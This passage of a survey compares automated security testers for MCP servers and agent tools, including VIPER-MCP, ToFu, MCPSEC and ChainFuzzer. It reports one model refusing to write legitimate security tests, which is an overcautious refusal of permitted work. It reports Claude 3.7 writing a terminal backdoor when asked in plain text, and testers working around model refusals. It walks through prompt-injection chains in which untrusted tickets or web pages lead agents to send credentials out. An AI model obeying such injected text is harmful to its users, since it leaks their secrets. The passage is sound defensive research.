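Without the anchor queries, VIPER-MCP still had the alert and the file, but not the name of the tool. It often targeted the wrong tool or wrote requests too vague to lead the agent to the sink, and it succeeded on 35 fewer servers.

The largest loss came from ignoring feedback when choosing which request to refine. This version dropped promising requests and kept refining unpromising ones. Its 40.8% miss rate still reflects some use of feedback, because it ran its requests and revised them. With a larger budget, it might have recovered some of the 43 servers it lost. The last version in the table could not choose between correcting the agent's choice of tool and correcting the argument, and it did about as badly as the version without anchor queries.

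These figures overstate the complete system's performance, because 67 of the 130 servers came from its own earlier discoveries, whose flaws it had already triggered once. If it triggered all of those flaws again, its ten misses were all among the 63 servers with flaws that other people had found, a miss rate of 15.9%. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to types of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover. That is consistent with all ten being among the 63, since its own discoveries could not include flaws of those types.

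The same selection probably exaggerates the losses of the reduced versions. The set would omit any flaw that only a reduced version would have found, unless someone else had reported it. The experiment with MCP-BiFlow has a similar bias because its alerts came from the full system. Still, without the link between code and tools, MCP-BiFlow lost 32% of its confirmed findings and VIPER-MCP lost 29% of its triggered servers. The two systems work quite differently, so their similar losses are some evidence that the link matters a great deal.

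### Refusals and rewritten arguments

Confirming a static alert through an agent shows that at least one model will send the dangerous argument, which a developer could otherwise dispute. It also gives the developer a working demonstration for testing the repair, and it removes alerts about values that an attacker turns out not to control.

Testing is difficult because models don't simply copy values into tool calls. Sun and colleagues describe a server called lanhu-mcp, with a tool that takes a web address and builds a file path from the project number in it. The code never checks that this value is numeric. When the test request included a hostile value, the model replaced it with an ordinary project number, and VIPER-MCP needed five rounds to produce a visible effect. In context-sync, a server with a Git tool, the model made the test value harmless by escaping its special characters, and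 that case took eight rounds. A tester who stopped after three rounds would have missed both vulnerabilities.

Models may also refuse outright, so the choice of model can decide the result. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on the 130 vulnerable servers with five models that were smaller or older than the GPT-5.4 they used elsewhere. They tried every combination of a model that writes and judges the test requests with a model that acts as the agent. They triggered flaws in between 0 and 88 servers, depending on the combination.

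Nearly all of this variation came from the model that wrote and judged the requests. With GPT-5.4-mini in that role, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 83 to 88 servers, whichever model was the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it triggered flaws in at most two, because Haiku refused to write security tests. Yet Haiku was hardly more resistant than the other models as the agent, triggering flaws in 83 servers when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests. A scan may therefore find nothing because the scanner's own model refused to write tests, and the server's users may still be exposed to flaws.

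Most failed attempts may nevertheless have failed because the call was not exploitable. For AgentFuzz, Liu and colleagues read the code for a random sample of 83 sink calls that the fuzzer had not reported as vulnerable. In 78 of them the user could not influence the sink, and in 4 a sanitiser protected it. The remaining one was vulnerable. It stored text from one message and used it only when a later message arrived, which AgentFuzz was not built to detect. At that rate, the fuzzer would have missed about ten flaws among all the calls it did not report, compared with the 34 it found. This estimate rests on a single case, so the true number could be anywhere from almost none to about 50.

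A test's success also depends partly on the model. AgentFuzz uses harmless test values, which a model has little reason to refuse. When Liu and colleagues substituted harmful values, they could still exploit all 34 flaws, but 14 of them only after finding a way around the model's refusals. They observe that agent developers often rely on instructing the model to reject dangerous requests, even where a simple check in the code would be enough.

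The author of an MCP server usually can't control which model users connect to it. If one model refuses to send an argument, the code is no safer, because another model may send it later. An auditor should therefore keep a static alert open after a failed exploit attempt until somebody has read the code and found the check that protects it. The auditor can also call the tool directly, without an agent, so that the model's behavior doesn't affect the test.

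### Flaws that the trace cannot reach

VIPER-MCP has no rules for SQL injection or code injection. The gap is modest if the disclosed cases are representative, since only 4 of the 53 vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues collected belong to those two classes. Covering these classes would require more queries, sinks and monitoring code but no change to the basic method.

A more serious omission is that taint analysis misses authorisation errors. If a tool lets anyone delete a record, the flaw is a missing check, and the record number that reaches the database may be valid. Taint analysis cannot determine who should be allowed to delete what. An analyser can search for handlers without any permission check, and missing authorisation was the most common finding of Kumar and colleagues. But many tools don't need such a check, so somebody still has to decide which do.

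A trace within one server's code also stops when a tool returns its result. If the model passes that result to another tool, the route to the dangerous operation runs partly through the model, where no code analyser can follow it. Such routes are common in at least some agents. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 20 agent applications, 302 of which required more than one tool.

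Even within a single tool, the static phase can fail to trace an argument to a dangerous operation. Programs in Python and JavaScript often choose which function to call only at run time, for instance by building the function's name from text. Such indirect calls caused 9 of LLMSmith's 25 misses. Hou and colleagues note that MCP-BiFlow may also miss handlers that a program generates while running. VIPER-MCP's agent can remove false alerts, but it can't find flaws that the static phase missed, because it tests only the routes that phase reported.

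The agent also needs the server to start, but some servers depend on a database, a paid account or another outside service that is unavailable during an automated scan. Sun and colleagues suggest simulating these services, which would help with simple ones. Their miss rate of 7.7% doesn't account for servers that won't start, because they included a previously disclosed flaw in the test set only if they had managed to run the server. When a server won't start, VIPER-MCP can run only its static phase, and the alerts remain unconfirmed.

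## Testing tools directly with hostile arguments

Calling a tool directly avoids the refusals and rewritten arguments that complicate testing through an agent. ToFu, which Ananto and colleagues published in October 2026, automates this kind of test. It uses a tool's metadata to infer which inputs the tool should reject, sends them, and checks what happens.

### Why a valid call proves so little

The orchestrator can check that a call fits the tool's schema, but it can't check who chose the values. Ananto and colleagues demonstrate this with an attack in which the model repeats text that the attacker supplied. The orchestrator treats the repeated text as a real call and has the tool run with the attacker's arguments unchanged. The researchers reproduced this in six orchestration frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. Their published transcript uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024,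 so it is poor evidence of how often a current model would comply. But if the attack works even occasionally, the tool's code can't assume that its arguments are safe.

Models don't reliably refuse harmful tool calls. In *MCP Safety Audit*, Radosevich and Halloran (2025) asked Claude 3.7 to use a file tool to add a backdoor to a user's terminal settings. When the command was encoded, Claude decoded it, recognised the danger and refused. But it added a similar command written in plain text, with only a warning.

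ToFu therefore treats every argument that fits the schema as potentially hostile. The tester can later investigate how an attacker would get the value past a model, but that is a separate, optional step.

Sun and colleagues apply a stricter standard by requiring an agent to trigger the flaw. A flaw that no agent would ever trigger does little harm to people who use the server through an agent, and a direct test can't show whether an agent would trigger it. But an agent can miss a real flaw by chance. On a server called directus-mcp, VIPER-MCP's agent called the suspect tool with a harmless public address, so it confirmed nothing, while ToFu sent hostile values and reported an SSRF flaw. The direct test seems better for deciding whether code needs a repair, while confirmation through an agent is more useful for deciding which repairs are urgent. The choice of test hardly matters for remote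 servers with no authentication, because an attacker can call their tools without a model.

### From a description to a test

A file-reading tool's description might limit it to a workspace folder, while its schema requires only that the path be a string. ToFu collects the tool's name, description and schema, and GPT-4.1 uses them to pick suitable checks from a list. Ananto and colleagues call these checks "sanitizers", although they detect unsafe behaviour and don't clean the data. Each check has four parts.

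| Part | What it defines | For the file tool |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability (A) | Which arguments the check fits | Arguments that hold a path, with names such as `path`, `file` or `dir` |
| Generation (G) | Which hostile inputs to try | Absolute paths, and relative paths that lead out of the folder |
| Oracle (O) | What must hold if the tool is secure | Every file that the tool opens is inside the workspace |
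| Instrumentation (I) | What to record during the run | The file operations and the paths they used |

The metadata usually won't reveal where the workspace is on a particular machine, so the tester has to enter its location in ToFu's configuration.

GPT-4.1 also writes about 11 starting inputs per tool, mostly by adapting hostile values from a prepared collection to the tool's schema. It can create PDFs, spreadsheets and archives for tools that expect a file. The underlying fuzzer, Atheris, then mutates these inputs and keeps any that cause new parts of the code to run. It changes only argument values, so the calls still fit the schema. Each tool gets 60 seconds, enough for around 2,700 calls at the typical rate of about 45 per second.

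While a Python tool runs, 21 monitors record its calls to functions such as those that open files, start programs or contact other machines. For the file tool, ToFu follows any symbolic links in each path that the code opened and checks whether the real location is inside the workspace. An attacker can't evade this check by writing the path in an unusual way, because it applies to the file that the tool opened. A call can fail the check even if it returns normally, which solves the main problem with crash-based fuzzers. For SSRF, ToFu checks the address that the server contacted. To detect data theft, it looks for a call that reads a sensitive file and then sends data out.

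GPT-4.1 chooses which checks apply, so its mistakes can affect the results even though it does not decide whether a particular run was a violation. Few tool descriptions mention any security restriction, so it often has to guess which restrictions the tool's author would have wanted.

### Tools that the tester can't see inside

The monitors work inside a Python process. They don't work on JavaScript servers, which made up 807 of the 1,404 servers with tools in Ananto and colleagues' collection. For those servers, ToFu relies mainly on the input and the response. It reports a flaw when

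V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x), E)

Here V(x) means that a check classifies the input x as forbidden, T(x) is the tool's response, and E is any side effect that ToFu detected. In other words, the tool accepted an input it should have refused.

GPT-4.1 defines beforehand what counts as a refusal for each tool. Under the strictest rule, the tool must return an error. A more lenient rule also accepts a harmless default, such as an empty list. If the tool is meant to accept the input, the check reports nothing.

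Ananto and colleagues work through an example in webpage-screenshot-mcp, a JavaScript server with a tool that takes a web address and returns a picture of the page. The code checked only that the argument was a well-formed URL. GPT-4.1 selected eight checks and set the expected result to an error if any of them flagged the input. When ToFu sent a URL that pointed to a file on the server's own disk, the tool returned an image of the file's contents. A URL for a folder produced an image of its listing. Only the word "webpage" in the metadata indicated that local files were off limits.

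This rule provides much weaker evidence than a monitor's record, because a tool can accept a bad input without doing harm. Suppose a file tool discards the folder part of every path and opens a file of the same name in the workspace. The tool is safe, but it would return normally on a hostile path, so ToFu would report it. For 326 of its 508 candidate bugs, ToFu observed the dangerous operation or found the hostile value unescaped in the output. For the other 182, the only evidence was that the tool reported success.

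ToFu can also miss real flaws because it treats any error as a refusal. If a vulnerable tool tries to fetch a page from an internal address where nothing is listening, the connection fails, the tool returns an error, and the server looks secure. A tester can prevent this by running a small web server at the internal address.

Redirects are harder to detect. A check on the input would miss Markdownify's redirect bypass because the first address looks harmless. A monitor on the connection would detect the redirect, but ToFu has no such monitor for JavaScript servers like Markdownify. Ananto and colleagues tested Markdownify, but it isn't among the ten servers whose results they list individually.

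### The 253 bugs and how serious they are

Ananto and colleagues started from 13,875 records in a public dataset of MCP projects. They kept active Python and JavaScript servers with at least ten GitHub stars and removed duplicates, which left 1,847 repositories. Their software could recognise tools in 1,404 of these. Only 273 returned at least one successful result when ToFu called them.

In those 273 servers, ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs. After reproducing them by hand and reading the code, the team rejected 103 as not vulnerable, so about 80% of the candidates were real. Merging 152 duplicates left 253 bugs in 118 servers. The bugs affected 343 tools, or 10% of the 3,405 tools in the 273 servers. But ToFu could execute only about 1,500 tools in a typical full run, so the share of tested tools with a bug is closer to 23%.

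| Type of bug | Number | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Returns markup from an argument without escaping it |
| Path traversal | 64 | Reads or writes files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Writes line breaks from an argument into a log, so an attacker can forge entries |
| SSRF | 7 | Contacts internal addresses |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Reads a sensitive file and sends it out in the same call |
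| Command injection | 3 | Lets an argument alter a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Fails to clean up |

Reflected output and log injection account for 173 of the 253, or 68%, and most of these are probably minor. Reflected output is dangerous on a web page, where a browser may run the markup as code. Here the output normally goes back to the model that generated the argument, so it adds no new information. The flaw still matters if the chat application displays tool results as HTML. Ananto and colleagues treat log injection as low impact when the log is only standard error or debug output. Many of the 58 log injection findings may be low impact for this reason, because a local MCP server uses standard output for protocol messages and so tends to send its logs to standard error.

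The main conclusion also fits reflected output and log injection badly. Ananto and colleagues write that tools frequently fail to enforce the semantics that their interfaces advertise, but the checks for these two types run on every call, whatever the description contains. An echo tool that returns its input unescaped still does what its interface advertises. Ananto and colleagues also added the check for reflected output late in development, after a run turned up flaws that no existing check covered. Without that check, the total would have been 138.

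The remaining 80 bugs better measure ToFu's usefulness to an auditor. The 64 path traversals stand out because a tool that writes outside its folder can do real damage, though it still matters whether the tool's author meant to restrict it to that folder.

Command injection made up about half of the disclosed vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues collected, but only 3 of the 253 bugs that ToFu found. Perhaps maintainers of servers with ten or more stars have already fixed the obvious cases. ToFu may also miss some cases because, when it has no monitor, it checks for command injection only in arguments whose names suggest a command. The dangerous argument in bytebot was a file path. On a JavaScript server, ToFu would probably test such a path for traversal and fail to detect that it was passed to a shell.

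### What the language model adds

Ananto and colleagues ran the full version of ToFu three times, then once with each of several parts removed. They didn't verify these results by hand, so the figures are for candidates and are higher than the final counts.

| Version | All candidates | Path traversal | SSRF | Command injection | Reflected output and log injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (first run) | 436 | 100 | 38 | 4 | 287 |
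| Model doesn't write starting inputs | 396 | 91 | 43 | 2 | 257 |
| Model doesn't select checks | 311 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 301 |
| No model at all | 293 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 289 |
| No starting inputs | 244 | 1 | 42 | 2 | 195 |

Without a language model, ToFu still finds about two thirds of its bugs, but that fraction is misleading because 289 of the 293 remaining candidates are of the two mostly minor types. It no longer finds any path traversal, SSRF or command injection. The model mainly helps by recognising that a string is a path or a web address, which makes it possible to test for these more serious flaws.

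The model matters much less for writing inputs. When a simple program filled in the schema from the prepared collection, ToFu found only 8% fewer candidates. With no starting inputs, it found 43% fewer, and path traversal candidates fell from 100 to 1. Random mutation evidently doesn't produce a working hostile path within a minute.

Skipping the selection and running all 74 checks on every tool didn't slow ToFu down, but it more than doubled the number of reports, and over 90% of those on newly flagged tools were false. It also revealed 13 real bugs that the normal version had missed. Five were SSRF flaws in a single WordPress server written in JavaScript, for which GPT-4.1 had chosen a check that works only in Python. Ananto and colleagues could fix that mistake fairly easily by telling the model which language the server uses.

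Removing the monitors reduced the number of candidates in Python servers from 169 to 107 but barely changed the number in JavaScript servers. ToFu's results for JavaScript are therefore probably less complete, so a clean result for a JavaScript server deserves less weight than one for a Python server.

### Longer and repeated runs

Of the 253 bugs, 231 appeared within the normal 60 seconds per tool. The other 22 came from 24-hour runs on 34 servers, and all appeared within the first 70 minutes. Ananto and colleagues conclude that time isn't what limits ToFu.

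That is mostly right, but the other 239 servers never had a long run. In the 34 that did, about a fifth of the reproducible bugs first appeared after the first minute. This implies that those 34 servers had about 110 of the 253 bugs and the rest had about 143. If long runs would also have found a quarter more bugs in the rest, ToFu missed around 35 for lack of time. An auditor testing one server can easily spend an hour on each tool.

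Repeating a short run helps too. The three complete runs found 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. About a fifth of each run's candidates were missing from at least one of the others. A single run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a tool is sound, even for flaws that ToFu can detect.

### Three other ways to test a running tool

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for documentation that misleads an honest agent. It first fuzzes a tool in isolation to find arguments that make it fail. A language model then writes ordinary user requests that would lead to those arguments, and ToolFuzz keeps the requests that cause an error when an agent handles them. For example, a map tool failed on queries of 100 characters or more, a limit that its documentation didn't mention.

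ToolFuzz also looks for wrong answers. It phrases the same question in several ways and checks whether the agent sends the same arguments and receives the same results. If both vary, and a language model also rates the answer as implausible, ToolFuzz reports a failure. It found that a tool for searching medical papers had returned one from 2024 when the user wanted papers from 2020, because the documentation omitted the date syntax. But Milev and colleagues examined 1,156 reported requests by hand and found that 534 (46%) were false alarms.

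ToolFuzz is unlikely to find security flaws. If a user asks for a file outside the workspace and the tool returns it, the agent's answer is correct and consistent, so ToolFuzz reports nothing. Its runtime errors may still be worth checking, since code that fails on one odd input sometimes handles others unsafely.

McpSafetyScanner, from Radosevich and Halloran, uses language models for the whole audit. The user supplies the configuration file that lists the servers. A "hacker" agent retrieves their tools, prompts and resources and works out how an attacker could exploit them. An "auditor" agent searches the web, research papers and Hacker News for similar vulnerabilities and ways to fix them. A "supervisor" agent combines their findings into a report with example attacks and advice. The audit took less than a minute with GPT-4o.

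Radosevich and Halloran call the scanner accurate, but they demonstrated it on only four servers, and their evidence is that it identified attacks they had already carried out. They report no false positive rate. Some of the findings also describe a tool's intended function. One warning was that an attacker could use a file-writing tool to add a login key to the user's account. This is true of any tool that can write to the folder where the keys are stored, and the scanner's recommended fix was to restrict that folder's permissions. Such a report is a quick way to learn what could go wrong with a set of servers, but it is not evidence that the code has a bug, because each finding is based only on a model's judgement.

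Padilla tested servers from the outside, as an attacker on the internet would. After searching eleven sources, including certificate logs, package registries and internet scanners, Padilla confirmed 640 live servers and ran a program called Corvus on 414 of them. The rest rejected the test messages, sent malformed responses or had gone offline. Corvus gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100, and Padilla manually reviewed those that scored 70 or more.

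A tester outside the server can observe only its responses and how long they take. In a server called frootai, text from a tool's argument went into the instructions for another language model and then appeared word for word in that model's responses, which is fairly direct evidence of a flaw. Timing is less conclusive. The epwforge server took 11.9 seconds to respond while trying to fetch an internal address at which Amazon's cloud issues credentials. Padilla infers that the credentials were within reach. But a connection that a firewall silently blocks also takes a long time to fail, so the delay shows at most that the server tried to connect, which is still a flaw but a less serious one.

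Corvus's automatic findings need similar caution. It flagged 47 servers for tool poisoning, 38 for command injection and 29 for SSRF, a total of 114 findings, but Padilla filed only 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds. Padilla hasn't yet measured how accurate the test modules are and advises treating the automatic counts as estimates.

| Tester | How it calls the tool | What it observes | What it reports |
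|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | Directly | Responses, and for Python also files, processes and network connections | Behaviour that breaks a check |
| ToolFuzz | Mostly through an agent | Arguments, results, errors and the agent's answer | Errors and implausible answers |
| McpSafetyScanner | Through agents | The tools, prompts and resources that a server offers | Attacks that a model considers possible |
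| Corvus | Directly, over the internet | The content, size and timing of responses | Suspicious responses, which Padilla then reviewed |

Only Padilla's test covers the server as its operator runs it, including its authentication and its position in the network. ToFu can reveal much more about the code, but it tests a copy on a researcher's machine, which may have different settings and no cloud credentials to steal.

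### Missing accounts and services

All these testers except perhaps McpSafetyScanner need a working tool, and many tools don't work in a laboratory. Of the 1,404 servers with tools in ToFu's collection, only 482 installed correctly and listed their tools. ToFu could execute a call on 417, and 273 returned a success. Ananto and colleagues attribute the last losses to servers that need credentials or an outside service, or that crash on startup. For ToolFuzz, Milev and colleagues used only 32 of 96 tools from the LangChain collection, because they wanted tools that work without an API key.

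Even the figure of 273 is generous, since one success was enough to qualify. ToFu executed all 123 tools of a server for the Sitecore publishing system, but only one succeeded, and the others failed at login. A server for Google Workspace also had just one working tool, because the test machine had no Google account. ToFu reported no bugs in either server, but this is little evidence that they are safe, because nearly all the code that handles arguments never ran.

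The gap probably affects tools that need an account, such as those for a company's email or customer database, much more than tools that work immediately, such as a calculator or a note store. Large surveys therefore probably do the least testing on the tools with the most valuable data.

ToFu also has trouble with state because it tests one call at a time. A tool that edits a record, for example, will fail if no earlier call has created one. When Wu and colleagues tested tools through an agent, they met similar obstacles, including missing files, missing credentials and requests for the user's approval. Their system, ChainFuzzer, adds the cause of a failure to the next prompt and retries until the calls succeed or it reaches a limit. Retrying this way can supply a missing file, but presumably not a paid account.

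An auditor testing a single server can do better than a survey by creating a test account, filling it with invented data and giving the server the account's credentials. The account should be disposable because hostile calls can do damage. During ToFu's evaluation, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions that it didn't own, and a third started processes without limit. Ananto and colleagues ran each fuzzer in a sandbox, but a sandbox on the tester's machine can't undo changes to a live account on another system.

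## Following untrusted content through results and across tools

A tester who calls one tool at a time can't find a flaw that appears only when tools are used together. Snyk Labs, Snyk's research team, describes a coding agent with three tools. One reads tickets from Jira, a system for tracking work, where in this case anyone could submit a ticket. Another reads files on the developer's machine, which may include credentials. The third sends web requests. An outsider could submit a ticket containing instructions to the model. When the developer asks the agent to deal with the ticket, the model may follow those instructions, read a credentials file and send its contents to the attacker in a web address.

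The vulnerability can exist even if none of the three tools contains a mistake. The ticket tool returns the ticket as its author wrote it, the file tool opens a file that the developer may read, and the web tool contacts an ordinary public address. Taint analysis could find a proper sanitiser on every path through their code and still miss the vulnerability, because the dangerous path between the tools goes through the model.

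The agent has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta". Invariant Labs calls this pattern a data leak toxic flow and gives each part a role: an untrusted content tool, a private data tool and a public sink tool, which can send information to the attacker or make it public. A destructive toxic flow needs only an untrusted content tool and a tool that can do something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money. One tool can fill several roles.

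### The number of combinations

A session can easily include dozens of tools. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, counted 41 in GitHub's official server alone. With 30 tools, an agent can call 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs of different tools and 30 × 29 × 28 = 24,360 ordered triples. At 15 minutes each, the average time VIPER-MCP needed per server, testing all the triples would take more than eight months.

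The data-leak pattern needs at most three tools, so any larger set that can leak data contains a set of three or fewer that already can. An auditor can therefore find leaks without checking every possible subset of the tools, which Invariant Labs (2025) argues is necessary and which for 30 tools means over a billion subsets. Longer sequences matter when data has to pass through several tools to become dangerous, for instance when one tool saves a file and another runs it.

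Either way, nobody can test everything, and the published methods differ mainly in how they discard combinations.

### MCPSEC and the first link

The most drastic way to reduce the number of tool combinations to check is to ignore combinations and assess only whether each tool brings outsiders' text to the model. Thirty tools then require 30 assessments. MCPSEC, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, does this from metadata alone, without reading the code or contacting the server, a setting they call "no-box". Of the 18,770 servers they found in the official registry, 3,007 (16.0%) had a remote address but neither a package to install nor a link to source code. Testing such a server live may also require planting hostile text on a public website, where other people's agents could read it.

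The method works because a tool's description limits what its code can be. If a tool is described as returning the comments on an issue, any correct implementation must carry those comments from the platform's storage to the model. The method makes an assumption about whether the code filters them on the way, which somebody can check later.

In the first stage, a language model (GPT-5.4 in the main experiment) lists the outside services, databases and caches that the tools probably use, including some with little evidence in the metadata. For each tool, it predicts which way data moves, whether an attacker could control any of it, and how the tool changes it. Ordinary code joins these predictions into routes and rejects any that don't connect an attacker's source to the tool's output. Zhang and colleagues let the model include doubtful guesses because the second stage can reject a wrong route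 but can't recover a missing one.

In the second stage, the language model rates each route on four points.

| Question | Highest risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the outside text arrive intact? | The tool returns it word for word | The tool summarises or reduces it |
| Who can plant it? | Anyone, or a supplier of software or data | Someone with an account on the platform, or only someone with local access |
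| Can the output express an instruction? | Free text | Hashes, identifiers or fixed choices |
| Does the tool defend against instructions? | No defence | Length limits, or better, filtering and redaction |

If at least one route looks exploitable, MCPSEC flags the tool and writes a short attack scenario, which Zhang and colleagues call a Theory-of-Concept. In one scenario, an attacker puts instructions in the description of a Slack user group. When someone else later renames the group, the tool for updating groups returns the unchanged description along with the new name. The source code supported this scenario, but testing it would have required a paid workspace and permission to manage its groups.

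#### What it found

Zhang and colleagues chose 20 popular open-source servers so that they could check MCPSEC's results against the code, which they hid from MCPSEC. They sampled up to ten tools from each server, 177 in total. To confirm a flaw, they planted a harmless marker in a source they controlled, such as an issue or a message, and checked whether the tool returned it. They then replaced the marker with hostile text inside their own copy of the server, to keep that text off public services. They confirmed that 95 tools were vulnerable.

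MCPSEC had flagged 94 of them. An agentic baseline found 81. It used GPT-5.4 with the same rating scheme and had a chance to revise its answers, but it did not reconstruct routes step by step. Of the baseline's 14 misses, 12 were in servers for collaboration services such as GitHub. The baseline tended to treat merging a pull request or looking up a user's profile as a trusted operation. MCPSEC considered the individual fields in the response, some of which a stranger can write, such as a pull request's title or a profile's biography.

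The analysis cost $1.65 per server on average, or about 19 cents per tool. The largest server in the sample, for GitLab, has 117 tools, so a full analysis of it would presumably cost about $22.

Zhang and colleagues report no precision or false positive rate because they don't treat the 82 flagged tools they left unconfirmed as safe. They couldn't test some of these without a paid account or a destructive action. Others returned no outside content, and a count of those would have allowed at least a partial false positive rate. The share of flagged tools that they confirmed is a minimum for precision.

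| Method | Tools flagged (of 177) | Confirmed flaws found (of 95) | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic baseline, GPT-5.4 | 98 | 81 | 83% |
| MCPSEC, GPT-5.4 | 143 | 94 | 66% |
| MCPSEC, Qwen3.8-27B | 154 | 95 | 62% |
| MCPSEC, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 164 | 95 | 58% |
| Flagging every tool | 177 | 95 | 54% |

The last row is a hypothetical scanner that does no analysis, and it has perfect recall. MCPSEC flagged four tools out of five, so its recall of 98.9% is much less impressive than it sounds. MCPSEC flagged 46 tools that the baseline passed, and the team confirmed only 13 or 14 of those. If all 82 unconfirmed tools were sound, the false positive rate would be 60% for MCPSEC and 21% for the baseline. An auditor with little time could reasonably prefer the baseline's shorter list.

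The true precision is probably somewhat above the minimum. Reviewers from the team read the source code and judged 35 of the 143 scenarios implausible and another 3 only partly plausible. They also ran the tools with harmless inputs, and 104 of the 143 returned outside content in a form that could hold an instruction. On this evidence, between two thirds and three quarters of MCPSEC's alerts are correct, which is good for a method that works without the source code.

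#### When does relaying text count as a flaw?

Zhang and colleagues call a tool vulnerable if text that an attacker controls can reach the model in a form that still works as an instruction, whether or not any model obeys it. They argue that an attack's success depends heavily on the wording and the model, but every attack needs a route from the attacker to the model. This is a sensible rule for a server's author, who can't choose which models will use the server, and it saves the auditor from repeating every test when a new model comes out.

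The rule also covers tools that work as intended. A web search tool has to return text from the web, and an email reader has to return emails. For many of the 95 tools, then, "vulnerable" means that the tool exposes the model to text from strangers, and the tool's author has nothing obvious to fix. A better model or a more careful orchestrator could make an attack much less likely without changing the count of vulnerable tools.

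Zhang and colleagues also found that 132 of the 143 flagged tools (92.3%) did not sanitise outside content at all. They see this as a widespread gap in defences, but it probably also reflects how little a sanitiser can do. They concede that length limits and rule-based filters give only partial protection. Some tools are safer because they return less. Of the 38 scenarios that reviewers judged to fail wholly or partly after reading the code, 24 involved a tool that reduced the outside content to data such as identifiers, counts or status codes, and only 6 involved an effective sanitiser. A tool that needs to report only that an update succeeded can leave out the old description, so the Slack tool does have a flaw to fix.

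How much harm the text can do depends on which other tools the agent can call. In a case study with Chrome's developer tools, the researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page they had prepared. The agent followed instructions on the page and used a tool that runs scripts in the browser to send stored login data, which was fake, to the researchers' server. MCPSEC assesses each tool in isolation, so an auditor can't use it to find out whether a flagged tool shares a session with another tool that would make such an attack possible.

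Code analysis has so far revealed little about how untrusted content moves through tool results and across tools. Hou and colleagues designed MCP-BiFlow to follow data in both directions between the model and the server, but at most seven of the 118 paths they confirmed involve text that a tool returns to the model.

### Sorting tools by role

Toxic flow analysis considers all the tools in an application together. Invariant Labs released a preview in mcp-scan in July 2025, and Snyk lists toxic flows among the threats that Agent Scan, the successor to mcp-scan, checks for. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes a scanner that first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, and marks each tool with properties such as how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. The scanner then identifies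 and scores the sequences that would lead to a security violation.

Classifying tools by role rules out most combinations. Suppose that, of 30 tools, 12 return untrusted content, 8 others read private data and 5 others can send data out. Only 12 × 8 × 5 = 480 of the 24,360 ordered triples then fit the data leak pattern. The auditor doesn't have to study all 480, because they all end in one of the same five tools, and disabling those five or moving them to a separate session breaks every one. Replacing one untrusted source with another doesn't help. Snyk Labs points out that in the Jira case, an agent that read public pull requests instead would have had the same flaw.

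The result depends on assigning each tool the right roles. Agent Scan works from tool names and descriptions, so a vague description could easily hide a role. The Slack tool is meant to change something, so a scanner could well miss that it also returns text a stranger may have written. The launch posts describe a framework that can add data from agents in production, but neither gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), called the technique promising but still in its early stages.

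Even with perfect labels, the analysis would produce many warnings. An assistant that can read email, open documents and send replies fits the data leak pattern, and people install assistants to do those things. The warning is correct because a hostile email could start a leak, but it isn't evidence that a particular model would follow the email's instructions.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) adds a check on the labels. Its framework, MCP-SEC (unrelated to MCPSEC), collects tool descriptions from public servers and sorts the tools by whether they can take in outside content, collect private data or disclose it. It then runs the tools to verify that they can perform the risky operation. This should remove tools that lack the abilities listed in their descriptions. MCP-SEC still tests only the parts of an attack, while ChainFuzzer aims to test the whole sequence.

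### Building chains backward from a dangerous operation

ChainFuzzer (Wu et al., March 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, writes it to a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's text run as code.

ChainFuzzer needs the tools' source code. It first searches for dangerous functions, such as those that run commands, execute code, send web requests, query databases or render templates (a template engine may evaluate expressions in the text it receives). A tool counts as a sink tool only if its inputs can influence what reaches such a function. Of the 998 tools in 20 popular open-source agent applications, 199 were sink tools.

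It then works backward to find tools that could supply the dangerous input. It links two tools directly if one returns something that the other accepts, such as a web address. It links them indirectly if one saves data that the other can later read or run. These rules produce many absurd chains, since most tools accept and return text. A language model therefore removes the chains that no agent would plausibly follow to complete a real task, such as summarising a document and then using the summary to create a database index.

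This left 2,388 chains, or about 119 per application. An average application had 50 tools, which can form 117,600 ordered triples, and many chains were longer than three tools. Wu and colleagues checked 200 chains by hand and found that all the links were real in 183 (91.5%). They didn't measure how many dangerous chains the rules or the language model discarded, so the recall of this step is unknown.

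To test a chain, ChainFuzzer writes a request for the agent to use the tools in the right order. The agent completed the whole chain in only 27% of runs with the first version of the request, and in 95% after ChainFuzzer repaired the requests. ChainFuzzer accepted a request once the agent had completed the chain five times in a row, and it reached this point for 2,213 of the 2,388 chains.

ChainFuzzer then puts a test value in the user's message or in outside content that a tool reads, and monitors the sink. If the model refuses the value, ChainFuzzer varies it and tries again. The oracle depends on the sink. For SSRF, for example, it requires the tool to send a request to an internal address or to one the testers designated.

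The 365 confirmed flaws consist of 121 command injections, 97 cases of SSRF, 79 code injections, 45 SQL injections and 23 template injections. Testing took an average of 3.4 hours per application. When Wu and colleagues removed the step that builds chains, ChainFuzzer found only 63 flaws, the same as the number that need a single tool. This result mostly follows from the design, because without chains ChainFuzzer could test only one tool at a time.

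Of the 365 flaws, only the 140 (38%) triggered by outside content are relevant to the problem of untrusted content. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of those needed more than one tool. In the other 225 cases, the test value came from the user's own message. Such flaws threaten a company that hosts an agent for strangers, but someone who runs an agent on their own computer gains nothing by attacking it. SSRF was the only type triggered more often by outside content than by user messages (53 cases against 44), probably because agents often take web addresses from pages they have read.

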